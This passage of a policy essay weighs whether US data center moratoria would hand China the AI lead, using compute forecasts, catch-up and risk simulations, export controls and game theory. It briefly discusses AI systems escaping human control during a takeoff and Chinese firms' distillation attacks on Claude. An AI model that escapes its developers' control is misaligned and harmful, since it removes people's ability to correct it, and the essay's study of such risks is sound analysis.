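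The largest American cloud companies were also projected to spend far more than their Chinese counterparts. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of roughly $764 billion in 2026 for the American companies and about $102 billion for the Chinese ones. Spending was growing at about 76% a year in the United States and, by some estimates, a little over 80% in China.

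Supporters of the objection also cite Beijing's plans. Chambliss and Conrad mention a $1.4 trillion target for China's AI industry and a plan to double its data center capacity by 2030. Qian warns against treating Chinese government targets as achievements, but even if China meets them, it would add much less capacity than the United States is expected to. Lacalle expects China's data center capacity to rise from 40 GW at the end of 2026 to more than 60 GW by 2030, while Rystad Energy expects the United States to add 121 GW over the same period. American additions would have to fall by about five-sixths to match China's, and even then each Chinese gigawatt would do less computing.

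### How long a complete freeze would take to erase the gap

Suppose the United States added no compute at all while China kept growing. A lead of 72% to 10% is 7.2-fold, so China would have to double its compute about 2.85 times to draw level (2 multiplied by itself 2.85 times is roughly 7.2). The time this takes is

years to draw level = 2.85 × China's doubling time in years

The faster of two sourced growth rates is the ministry's 146% a year, which means a doubling about every nine months. The slower comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which expects the compute available to China to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That is growth of 91%, or a doubling about every thirteen months.

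The table also shows two cases in which American compute keeps growing, but more slowly than it does now.

| Growth of American compute | Time to draw level if China grows 146% a year | Time to draw level if China grows 91% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (complete freeze) | 2.2 years | 3.0 years |
| 50% a year | 4.0 years | 8.1 years |
| 100% a year | 9.5 years | Never |

A complete freeze would therefore erase the American lead in compute in two to three years, so the objection holds against any proposal for an indefinite, total and unilateral stop. If China had twice as much compute as Epoch estimates, it would need one fewer doubling and would draw level nine to thirteen months sooner. The example covers only compute, and a lead in models can shrink faster or slower, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models.

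China would also have trouble sustaining either growth rate. Growing 7.2-fold from 4.6 million H100 equivalents would bring China to about 33 million, which means adding more than 28 million. Huawei's entire output in 2026 is under 900,000. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that the market research firm IDC expects AI chip shipments in China to grow by only 19% this year. Better chips will make computing power grow faster than shipments, but the rapid growth in the forecasts depends heavily on foreign hardware. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to supply about 65% of China's compute in 2027.

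In the institute's forecast, more than 40% of the growth in China's compute comes from what Chinese companies rent abroad, which rises from 1 million H100 equivalents to 2.8 million. A US rule in force since November 19 requires a license to supply chips to foreign data centers that give Chinese companies more than a small amount of compute. If the rule kept rented compute at 1 million and nothing replaced the loss, China's total would grow 52% in 2027. At that rate, China would take about 4.7 years to close the gap under a complete American freeze.

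Nobody knows yet how well the rule will work. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it firmly, and notes that an exemption for recommendation systems, which choose what users see, could become a large loophole. The rule also does not yet cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. Some new American data centers might therefore add to China's compute.

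### Why real moratoria fall far short of this

No restriction in force comes close to a complete freeze. Even in Rystad Energy's most restrictive case, the state pauses would leave American capacity only 4% short at the end of 2029. At the two growth rates above, China's compute grows 4% in two to three weeks.

Lacalle gives much larger figures. He says the Texas pause put almost 20% of the American pipeline at risk of delay, and that local opposition blocked or delayed about $198 billion of projects in the first half of 2026, against total AI investment of $690 billion to $725 billion for the year. But the pipeline includes many speculative projects. The $198 billion is also the full value of proposals that developers would have paid for over several years, so it can't be compared directly with one year's spending.

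Chambliss and Conrad count at least 300 communities with moratoriums or bans, but that number is also a poor measure, since most of those places had no large project to stop.

Only the freeze proposed in Congress could resemble the worked example, especially if its undefined ban on "upgrading" covered new chips in existing buildings. Nvidia claims its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. If that held in practice, and operators could adapt their cooling and racks, replacing those older chips could multiply a site's compute several times over without new buildings. A construction freeze that allowed such upgrades would give up far less of the lead than one that banned them.

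Lacalle thinks the bill's proposed ban on chip exports would delight Beijing, which could then supply the countries that Washington had cut off. But China would have few chips to export for several years, because Huawei can't meet demand at home. The ban would also deprive China of most of the American chips its own growth depends on.

A freeze without such a ban could hurt the United States. Nvidia would still have chips to sell but far fewer American data centers to put them in, so it would press harder for permission to sell to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, would give it more computing power than it could produce itself before 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. With those chips, China could quickly take advantage of the American freeze.

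### Alexander's reply and Krishnan's answer

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts the idea of a race but argues that safety rules cost too little to affect it. He puts the American advantage in compute at tenfold, which he thinks is worth one to two years. The safety bills he discusses require companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He estimates that they add 1% to training costs, and that the next round of rules might add another 1%. With both, a company that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could still train one about 9.8 times bigger.

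Alexander considers chip sales a far greater threat. He cites Institute for Progress projections for 2026 in which the United States adds 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggles chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continues, and only about twice as much if Washington permits large sales. He finds it odd that some people who warn against safety rules for the sake of the race also favor those sales. Sacks, for example, said that every month counts but pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's exports. His inconsistency suggests that the administration could protect the lead more by tightening chip controls than by overriding local moratoriums, though it does not refute the objection.

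In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion. Krishnan doubts that the cost of rules can be separated from the rest of a company's work. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thinks it slows the business by much more than that. Rules also tend to accumulate, and ambitious researchers may avoid companies with heavy compliance. If the full burden is many times the direct cost, Alexander's calculation fails.

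Neither man is writing about data center construction. Alexander's figure of 1% or 2% does not apply to a national freeze, which would have a far larger effect. He concedes that the Chinese threat would be a relevant objection to rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially, especially once China has solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s. The effect of the state pauses, about 4% of capacity in a severe case, is closer to his figure.

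Krishnan's worry about hidden burdens applies less to limits on buildings. A permit pause mainly affects opening dates and megawatts, which outsiders can check, and it doesn't require researchers to clear their experiments with lawyers. Some effects could still go uncounted, such as the time executives spend on local disputes or the sites developers never propose. These effects would have to be very large to turn a setback of a few weeks into the loss of the lead.

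### Whether China is running a different race

Alexander divides the competition into three levels: compute, the models that companies train with it, and the applications that use those models. He thinks China accepts being a year or two behind on the first two and hopes to win on the third by putting somewhat weaker AI into factories, robots, drones and weapons, while stronger American models run in data centers and answer questions. On this view, a slightly smaller or larger American lead in models would hardly affect China's plan.

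Krishnan thinks this argument relies too much on what Chinese leaders now say and believe. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The Chinese government has also redirected huge sums quickly when it saw a strategic opportunity. But Chinese leaders could change their minds faster than the country could obtain chips. Epoch expects China's efforts to make the most advanced chipmaking machines to succeed only after 2030, so Krishnan's warning is more persuasive for the next decade than for the next three years.

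The idea that China is running a different race is also a weaker defense of data center limits than of safety tests, because applications need compute too. If American companies responded to a shortage by protecting research and cutting what they offer customers, a construction limit would hurt the country in applications, where Alexander thinks China is strongest. China faces the same problem, since ChinaTalk notes that even copied or stolen models need compute to run at scale. Chinese factories can build the robots, but a chip shortage limits how much advanced AI is available to run them.

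### Whether winning brings a decisive advantage

The first premise has a milder and a stronger version. Lacalle uses the milder one, that AI already improves targeting, logistics, electronic warfare and intelligence analysis, and he compares compute today with steel output in the twentieth century. His claim is plausible. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects China to have an equally good one within months. A lead of months gives the United States real power, but only while the lead lasts.

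The stronger version of the objection is that the first country to build sufficiently powerful AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains this reasoning before arguing against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. A country that controlled it could automate most labor, speed up its science and economy, and use the gains to achieve military superiority.

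The choice facing two countries can be modeled as a game with payoffs. If neither races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both do better if neither races than if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest form of the competition objection. The objection is strongest against unilateral limits, because a country that holds back alone risks getting 0.

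Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the case for racing gets the payoffs wrong. Racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit, even for the winner, because a developer in a hurry gives up some caution and may lose control of what it builds. A rival that expected to be dominated might start a war to prevent it. They also question whether the winner could dominate the losers completely. Without a decisive advantage, they note, competition in AI has no finish line, just as competition over GDP has none. Countries that fall behind can resist the leader together and may catch up.

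Alexander makes a similar point about ordinary technologies in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten). Thomas Edison may have won the race to electricity, but this didn't change the balance of power, and every developed country has electricity today.

AI might be different mainly because it can help to improve itself. If AI systems took over AI research, progress might speed up enough to turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one before the follower reached the same stage. Krishnan writes that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, losing would make the United States something like Europe, but if it becomes godlike, "losing is forever".

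The evidence from 2026 does not settle which it will be. METR found faster progress in OpenAI's pretraining this year, which makes rapid self-improvement more plausible. But Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, and that lead has not given the United States anything like domination.

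Sacks is right that rapid self-improvement would make every month of the lead more valuable. But it would also give developers less time to notice that a system was escaping their control, and a country that lost control of its AI would not have won anything. People who expect an intelligence explosion therefore have the best reason both to fear falling behind and to want a slower pace.

### Whether Chinese leadership would be worse

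Supporters of the objection usually worry about political freedom. An authoritarian government with a decisive advantage could entrench its control at home and extend it abroad, with no elections to remove it. Lacalle adds a milder concern, that countries unable to get American compute in time will accept Chinese equipment, standards and political influence. Many critics of the objection share these fears. Alexander writes that people who appreciate what superintelligence could do are naturally reluctant to let dictators have it.

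It is less clear that a Chinese lead in AI would be less safe technically. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese developers tend to rush their models out, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI often hold theirs back for months. Most Chinese developers also let anyone download their best models, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. But Chinese companies do these things because they are behind and trying to win customers, and they might act differently if they led. An AI that escaped human control would be dangerous whichever country built it, so that risk would remain even if the United States won a reckless race.

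The fourth premise is a reasonable political judgment, but it concerns whether the United States or China leads. The state pauses would only make a large American lead slightly smaller. Lacalle's point about deterrence still applies to the smaller lead, but a difference of a few weeks is a weak reason to reject a measure with other benefits.

The first and fourth premises hold in moderate forms, though nobody has shown that leadership would be decisive. The second holds for a complete freeze lasting years, but not for the restrictions now in force. The third is true only to the extent that Washington lets China buy or rent American chips. The objection is therefore strong against a long national freeze combined with loose export controls, but weak against a single state withholding permits for a year.

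## How long a leading country can slow down before it is overtaken

A leading country could pause for longer than its lead before the follower caught up, because the follower's progress depends partly on the leader's. Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, and they would soon have less to learn if American developers stopped producing new ones. Amodei's version of the competition objection assumes instead that a seven-month lead would allow a seven-month pause.

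In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how long a leading country can slow down before it is overtaken. Most of the paper is about a pause that two rivals agree on, but it starts with a leader that slows down alone while the follower keeps racing.

### How a follower catches up

The raw lead is how many months the follower is behind while both countries keep advancing. Catch-up time is how many months the leader could stop advancing before the follower caught up.

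Call the gap in capability between the two countries *G*. The follower advances by its own research, at speed *a*, and by diffusion, which is progress that comes from copying or learning from the leader. Diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month. It is fast when the leader is far ahead and there is much to copy, and slow when the follower is nearly level. Together,

follower's speed = *a* + δ*G*

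If the follower has been keeping pace with the leader, the raw lead is the time it needs to cover the gap at this speed:

raw lead = *G* / (*a* + δ*G*)

Now suppose the leader stops. The follower closes the gap at speed *a* + δ*G*, but this speed falls as *G* shrinks. The quantity *G* + *a*/δ therefore decays exponentially at rate δ, and the follower draws level when only *a*/δ is left of it. Solving for the time this takes gives

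catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δ*G* / *a*

Catch-up time divided by the raw lead is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, where ln is the natural logarithm and *u* is the ratio of the speed of diffusion to the speed of the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. Without diffusion, catch-up time equals the raw lead, so Amodei's budget is exactly right for a rival that does all its own research at a steady speed. The leader can pause for longer if the rival depends more on copying.

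If the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is twelve, the ratio is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the start and closes about 13% of the gap each month. The table shows this case over the year. One unit of capability is one month of progress at the speed both countries had before the leader stopped.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Speed from own research | Speed from diffusion | Total speed |
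|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. It makes only six months' worth of progress in that year, so the leader's pause delays the follower by six months too. The competition objection usually leaves out that a rival that has been copying the leader can't keep up its pace when the leader slows down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the same point about China, whose companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse American methods to steal.

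The twelve months, though, are an assumption that the model does not test. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan takes these estimates as given and calculates how much diffusion they imply. For catch-up to take a year, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress if the raw lead is four months, or 58% if it is eight. Nobody has measured the real share, so although the model explains how a leader could have a year to spare, it can't establish that the United States does.

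The real figure may be lower. In Gan's full simulation, where compute keeps growing and AI speeds up research, the follower's own research runs at 0.131 of the leader's speed at the same capability and date. The simulation also assumes that doubling research speed takes four times the compute, so the follower's research speed is what it would get from only 1.7% of the leader's compute. Epoch AI puts China's share of compute at 10% and the United States' at 72%, which gives China about 14% as much. If research compute followed the same proportion, China's own research would run at about 0.37 of the American speed. Gan also tests stronger followers that start six months behind, and they catch up in 9.1 months at a ratio of 0.27 and 7.6 months at 0.42. At its estimated ratio, China would catch up in roughly eight months, which is longer than the six-month lead but well short of a year.

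### Slowing down without stopping

A leader can also slow down without stopping. The gap then shrinks until the follower has slowed to the leader's speed. In the constant-speed version of the model, the follower never overtakes the leader if the leader moves at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. In the worked example, that minimum is only a fifth of the leader's previous speed.

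Staying ahead this way reduces how long the leader could later stop completely before being overtaken. At half its old speed, the leader in the example would have its gap shrink from 6 units toward 2.2, and its catch-up time from twelve months toward just under seven. A government that planned to slow down for years and halt only if something went badly wrong would have much less time for the halt.

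In the full simulation, Gan finds that the leader must keep at least 0.86% of its compute on capability research to stay ahead indefinitely, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader keeps only 0.5% on it, the follower overtakes after about 20 months.

### The simulated risk of catastrophe

People who want to slow down usually want to reduce danger, and they care about keeping the lead mainly as a condition for slowing down. Gan therefore also simulates the danger. The simulation covers a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months, using 5% of its compute for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

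Each month carries some chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The chance rises with how capable the models in use are and how fast developers train more capable ones, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. The follower starts six months behind, races throughout, and gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. In the main version, all danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff.

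| Leader's policy | Probability of catastrophe | Part that begins with the leader's AI | Part that begins with the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 12-month pause, compute moved to safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| 12-month pause, compute moved to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Best fixed research share (5%), with 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 49% | 47% |

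(The parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.)

These percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. They are based on a 75% chance that the leader's own takeoff at full speed ends in catastrophe, a figure the AI Futures Project gave only as an example. If that chance were 25%, the risk from the race would be 28% instead of 80%. The differences between policies are more informative than the percentages themselves, and each difference has an identifiable cause.

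If the leader doesn't slow down, it causes most of the danger because it reaches every dangerous level first. It crosses the second half of the capability range, where three-quarters of its risk lies, in about three months, so the takeoff ends before the follower has spent much time there.

If the leader pauses for safety research at the start of the takeoff, when its AI systems are still relatively safe, waiting adds little risk. The leader moves the half of its compute that went to capability research into safety, which in the model's equations more than doubles the rate at which it gains safety knowledge. That knowledge protects every later AI system. The follower catches up by the end of the year, but the leader then pulls ahead again because its research is more than seven times as fast.

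The leader's compute has also quadrupled during the pause, so the leader needs only about 11 months to finish instead of 18. Because of this overhang, a twelve-month pause postpones the end of the takeoff by little more than five months. The large fall in risk therefore comes mostly from the knowledge gained during the pause rather than from the later finish.

In a pause that serves customers, the compute that went to research runs existing models for paying users instead, and dedicated safety research also stops. Some safety knowledge still accumulates, because Gan assumes that half of the normal learning needs no dedicated compute. The risk falls by only 9 points, compared with 51 points for a pause of the same length spent on safety.

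If the leader puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety throughout the takeoff, it lasts about 33 months in the model. The leader's AI becomes much less dangerous because the leader has more safety knowledge at every stage, but the follower's AI becomes more dangerous because the follower has longer to reach the risky levels. Slowing down further makes the follower's AI even more dangerous. At a capability research share of 0.85%, the lowest that keeps the leader ahead to the end, the takeoff lasts 47 months and the total risk is back up to 67%.

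Much of the benefit again comes from the safety work. If the leader cuts its research share but leaves safety at the usual 5%, the lowest risk it can reach is 57%. It can reach the same risk without slowing capability research by raising safety to 25% and taking the increase from its customers' share.

A monthly ceiling on risk slows the leader just enough to keep its risk at the limit each month, and moves the compute this frees into safety research. Risk is low early in the takeoff, so the ceiling has its main effect late, when the leader already has very capable models. The leader then spends many months at a dangerous level while the follower, which has no ceiling, builds equally capable models with less safety knowledge. The ceiling would lower the risk from the leader's AI from 75% to 65% if there were no rival, but with a rival it raises the total risk from 80% to 97%. A rule that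 lets companies use only older models for AI research fails in the same way, raising the total to 87%.

The simulated result for the risk ceiling conflicts with the AI Futures Project's preferred policy. The group thinks a well-run ceiling, enforced by independent assessors, would be better than fixed compute shares because it slows development late, when the danger is greatest and models are capable enough to help with safety. But its version would be more flexible than the simulated one. It would set the ceiling at a level that keeps the United States ahead, relax it if China sped up, and reward companies for using safer designs or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. The group also accepts that slowing down at lower capability levels may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy models. Even so, the simulation gives a good reason to consider rivals when judging a domestic rule.

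### If the follower's danger continues

These results depend heavily on the assumption that all danger ends when the leader finishes. Gan suggests that the winner might use its AI for some defensive intervention that makes the follower's AI safe, but the model does not include one. If the follower instead completes its own takeoff, the twelve-month safety pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, because it makes the leader's AI much safer but does little to make the follower's safer.

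The risk then depends mostly on what the follower knows about safety. If it gains half of the leader's safety progress on top of its own, the risk with the pause falls from 94% to 47%. The same sharing lowers the risk in a full-speed race only from 99% to 94%, because a racing leader has much less knowledge to share. Under this assumption, either the pause or the sharing alone lowers the risk by only about five percentage points.

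The length of the takeoff matters too. When Gan extends it from 18 to 36 months, a unilateral pause still helps, but it leaves a 49% risk, compared with 87% for a race. The pause works best if the leader begins it about 15 months into the takeoff.

### A building freeze in the same model

None of these simulations includes a limit on data centers, so the 29% is not evidence of what a moratorium would do. In the model, compute doubles every six months whatever the leader does, and a slowdown only moves it between research, safety and customers. A construction limit reduces total compute and leaves companies to decide how to use what remains. A company short of compute would probably protect its capability research, and no law on data centers in 2026 required it to do more on safety.

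Gan's numbers give a rough estimate of how long a leader could keep its position if its compute stopped growing. At equal capability, the follower's own research starts at 0.131 of the leader's speed. If the leader's research compute is frozen from the start of the takeoff and the follower's research capacity keeps doubling every year, as in the model, the follower needs about 2.9 doublings, or about 35 months, to match the leader's research speed. Until then, the follower cannot overtake a leader that keeps working at full effort, because diffusion stops when the two are level and the follower has only its own slower research to rely on.

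By the same equations, the frozen leader would take about 32 months instead of 18 to complete the takeoff, and would still finish first.

But the 35-month figure assumes a very weak follower. If the follower had 14% of the leader's compute, as China does, it would catch up in about 17 months at the model's growth rate. However, the model assumes that compute quadruples every year, which is much faster than the estimates for China. Using China's figures for both starting compute and growth gives 2.2 to 3.0 years, the same time a complete freeze would take to erase the American lead in compute. Thirty-five months is therefore near the top of a plausible range, and the time would be shorter if the leader sold its unused chips to the follower.

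Another reason for caution is that a freeze, like the risk ceiling, would delay the leader mostly late in the takeoff, so it could let the follower come close at the most dangerous stage. A freeze would hardly slow the leader at the start, but by the end it would hold the leader to about a third of the speed it would otherwise have had at that capability. The fixed 5% research share would slow the leader most at the start, to about a third of normal speed, and by the end would allow about three-quarters.

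### Slower research by the follower

A leader can also gain time by slowing the follower. Under the formula for catch-up time, a small percentage cut in the follower's own research lengthens catch-up time by that percentage of the raw lead. A small cut in diffusion lengthens it by that percentage of the difference between catch-up time and the raw lead. If the raw lead is six months and catch-up time is twelve, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. Gan also simulates larger changes, and in each case the leader pauses for safety research for as long as it can without losing its lead.

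| Change to the follower | Catch-up time (months) | Longest safety pause (months) | Probability of catastrophe with that pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 12.0 | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 13.4 | 24% |
| Own research is 25% slower | 13.5 | 13.5 | 24% |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 | 15.2 | 18% |

Chip controls correspond to the two middle cases. Their effect is modest because most of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion, and because the effect of slower growth has little time to accumulate within a year. They matter more when the leader slows down for several years without stopping, since the speed of the follower's own research then determines how slowly the leader can go without being overtaken.

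Until November, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The licensing rule that took effect on November 19 closes much of this route. Its threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, less than 1% of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the threshold applies to linked data centers together as well as to single sites, and the rule covers chips already installed abroad if their operator later begins renting that much compute to Chinese companies. A Chinese company also can't avoid the rule by having someone else train a model for it on rented chips, according to Jones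 Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The rule targets Chinese customers, unlike the tax Trump has threatened on American data centers overseas. American companies can still send advanced chips to their own sites in Southeast Asia if they file monthly reports.

The first reported effects are large for the most exposed companies. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, rents most of its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of that compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which relies on unnamed sources. The rule could also push the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer, into 2027. Taking twice as long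 over each model would halve a developer's speed, a deeper cut than the 25% in the simulation.

But not every Chinese developer depends this heavily on rented chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centers, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Moonshot is also looking for compute in Europe. The rule applies there too, but Moonshot may hope to find providers that are below the threshold or have a license.

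Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The Commerce Department will decide applications case by case and could approve many of them. The legal basis could also be challenged. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the department used to advise that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority. The department now maintains that renting such compute to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

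Over a longer period, controls may also push the follower to find ways to use fewer chips. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that after the American chip controls of October 2022, Chinese research shifted toward methods that save compute, such as compressing models. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers also made many more copies of open language-model projects to work on, an increase about twelve times as large as among American developers. These are associations, and Chinese companies had other reasons to save compute and publish their models. But if the controls caused part of the shift, they slow the follower's research less than they slow its supply of chips. Open models also let other countries, including the United States, use what China learns.

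Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the gap between American and Chinese models would widen in the near term, but that the move to Chinese chips could leave China less vulnerable later. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. A domestic slowdown that depends on chip controls is therefore safer in the next few years than in the 2030s.

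### Slower diffusion

In the simulation, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to catch-up time, more than twice as much as halving the growth of the follower's research capacity. Diffusion here means everything the follower learns from the leader's methods, whether by reading published research, studying products or stealing. In 2026, companies and governments fought more over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, than over any other form of diffusion.

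Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can use the same technique to acquire abilities with a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out. In that February statement, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September, Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

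These counts indicate how much the follower's companies wanted the data, but they don't measure how much of their progress came from it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. The White House alleged that Moonshot had built it with help from Anthropic's Fable model, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot says the improvement came from changes to the model's architecture. Both explanations could be partly true, and knowing how much each contributed would help show how close the real diffusion share is to the 81% in Gan's simulation.

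Better defenses now seem to be having an effect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. One source in The Business Times says that such safeguards have helped to delay Z.AI's flagship, and another says that they have slowed Moonshot. These delays are good evidence that distillation was helping both companies, because blocking it would not otherwise have slowed them.

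However, a 99% cut at one company may reduce diffusion by much less, because copying moves to the easiest available source, much as data centers do. Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. Protections against copying therefore have to cover every leading developer before diffusion falls by a similar amount. An editor at Semafor argues that governments cannot stop software at the border and that countries should strengthen their own defenses against the risks.

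Limits on distillation also take effect sooner than limits on compute. Chan told VOA that distillation limits affect post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks, and so delay the smaller updates that companies release between flagship models. Compute limits affect the long pretraining runs behind the flagships. A government that wanted extra months soon would gain more from distillation limits, while one preparing for a slowdown in 2028 would have time for both.

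Even if diffusion stopped completely, the leader would have limited time. Gan's formula for a follower that relies only on its own research gives a catch-up time of about 20 months if that research stays at 13.1% of the leader's speed. A follower that already had the leader's compute and copied nothing would close a six-month lag in 4.4 months.

The formula also leaves out theft. A follower that steals a finished model could close a gap of any length in a day, instead of closing a share of it each month. The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies are far from secure against a hostile state, so racing to build superhuman AI could give China the same AI shortly afterward. It argues that slowing down while improving security as fast as possible might leave the United States with a larger lead when the lead matters most. That is plausible if companies use the time to improve security,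 but a limit on data centers does not make them do so. The November rule also removed an export control on model weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model), though the department had already said it would not enforce that control.

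## Whether rivals answer restraint with restraint

A rival could respond to a one-country limit in three ways, and it would have different incentives for each. Most versions of the competition objection assume that the rival keeps racing whatever the leader does, as does Gan's simulation of a leader that slows down alone.

- *It slows down too.* A government might do this if it fears the technology itself, or if it was racing mainly because it feared being left behind.
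- *It carries on unchanged.* This is likely if something other than the leader determines its pace, such as its supply of chips or demand from its own companies.
- *It speeds up.* A distant follower may not think first place is worth the cost of trying. If the leader's pause brings first place within reach, the follower has a new reason to spend.

China's chip shortage makes it difficult for the country to accelerate much in the next few years. Chinese developers would also slow down somewhat if they had fewer new American models to copy, but that slowdown would be involuntary and would end when the Americans resumed. Whether China would choose to slow down depends on how much its leaders fear a catastrophe compared with how much they fear losing.

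### A race with a shared danger

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI companies that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold also advances, at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, a disaster could strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*.

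Until a disaster happens, a company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate, β. The danger of racing rises as the companies move further above the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an effective hazard, λ, the constant risk that would make racing as unattractive as the real, changing risk makes it.

| Effective hazard | What can last | Why |
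|---|---|---|
| Low: λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing | Profits grow fast enough to outweigh the danger even when both companies race |
| Middle: λ between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | Both companies gain if both pace, but each prefers to race against a rival that will never slow down |
| High: λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing | Racing isn't worth the danger even against a rival that never slows down |

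The factor 1 − *g* is the speed a company gains by racing instead of pacing. Faster safety progress reduces this gain, which helps pacing.

A rival's expected response matters most in the middle region. In one of the paper's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, the effective hazard is 0.9, and the leader is on the safety threshold with a small lead. If the leader races, its future profits are worth 0.345 on the paper's scale. If it slows down and the follower draws level and keeps racing, they are worth 0.340. If the follower draws level and then slows down too, the same formulas give 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees at least a one-in-six chance that the follower will reciprocate. The required chance is this low partly because the hazard is close to the upper cutoff.

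In all three regions, a follower that is behind has good reason to keep racing. Only the most advanced AI creates danger in this model, so the follower earns more by catching up without adding to the danger. The leader can reduce the danger by pausing, and in the middle and high regions it may do so while the follower races. So if a follower kept racing during the first months of an American slowdown, that would not prove that restraint had failed. Its intentions would become clear only once it caught up, when the United States would no longer have a lead.

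The leader also has to act early enough. If its AI is already far enough above the safety threshold, it does better to keep racing, because safety would take a long time to catch up and the danger would continue throughout the wait.

The players are companies, although Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments should find pacing easier in one respect, because they lose more than profits in a disaster. But they may also care more about their relative position, which in the model means that β is close to α. The lower cutoff then falls toward zero while the upper one doesn't change, so almost any moderate risk lies between the two. Two governments that care mainly about being ahead of each other could therefore settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

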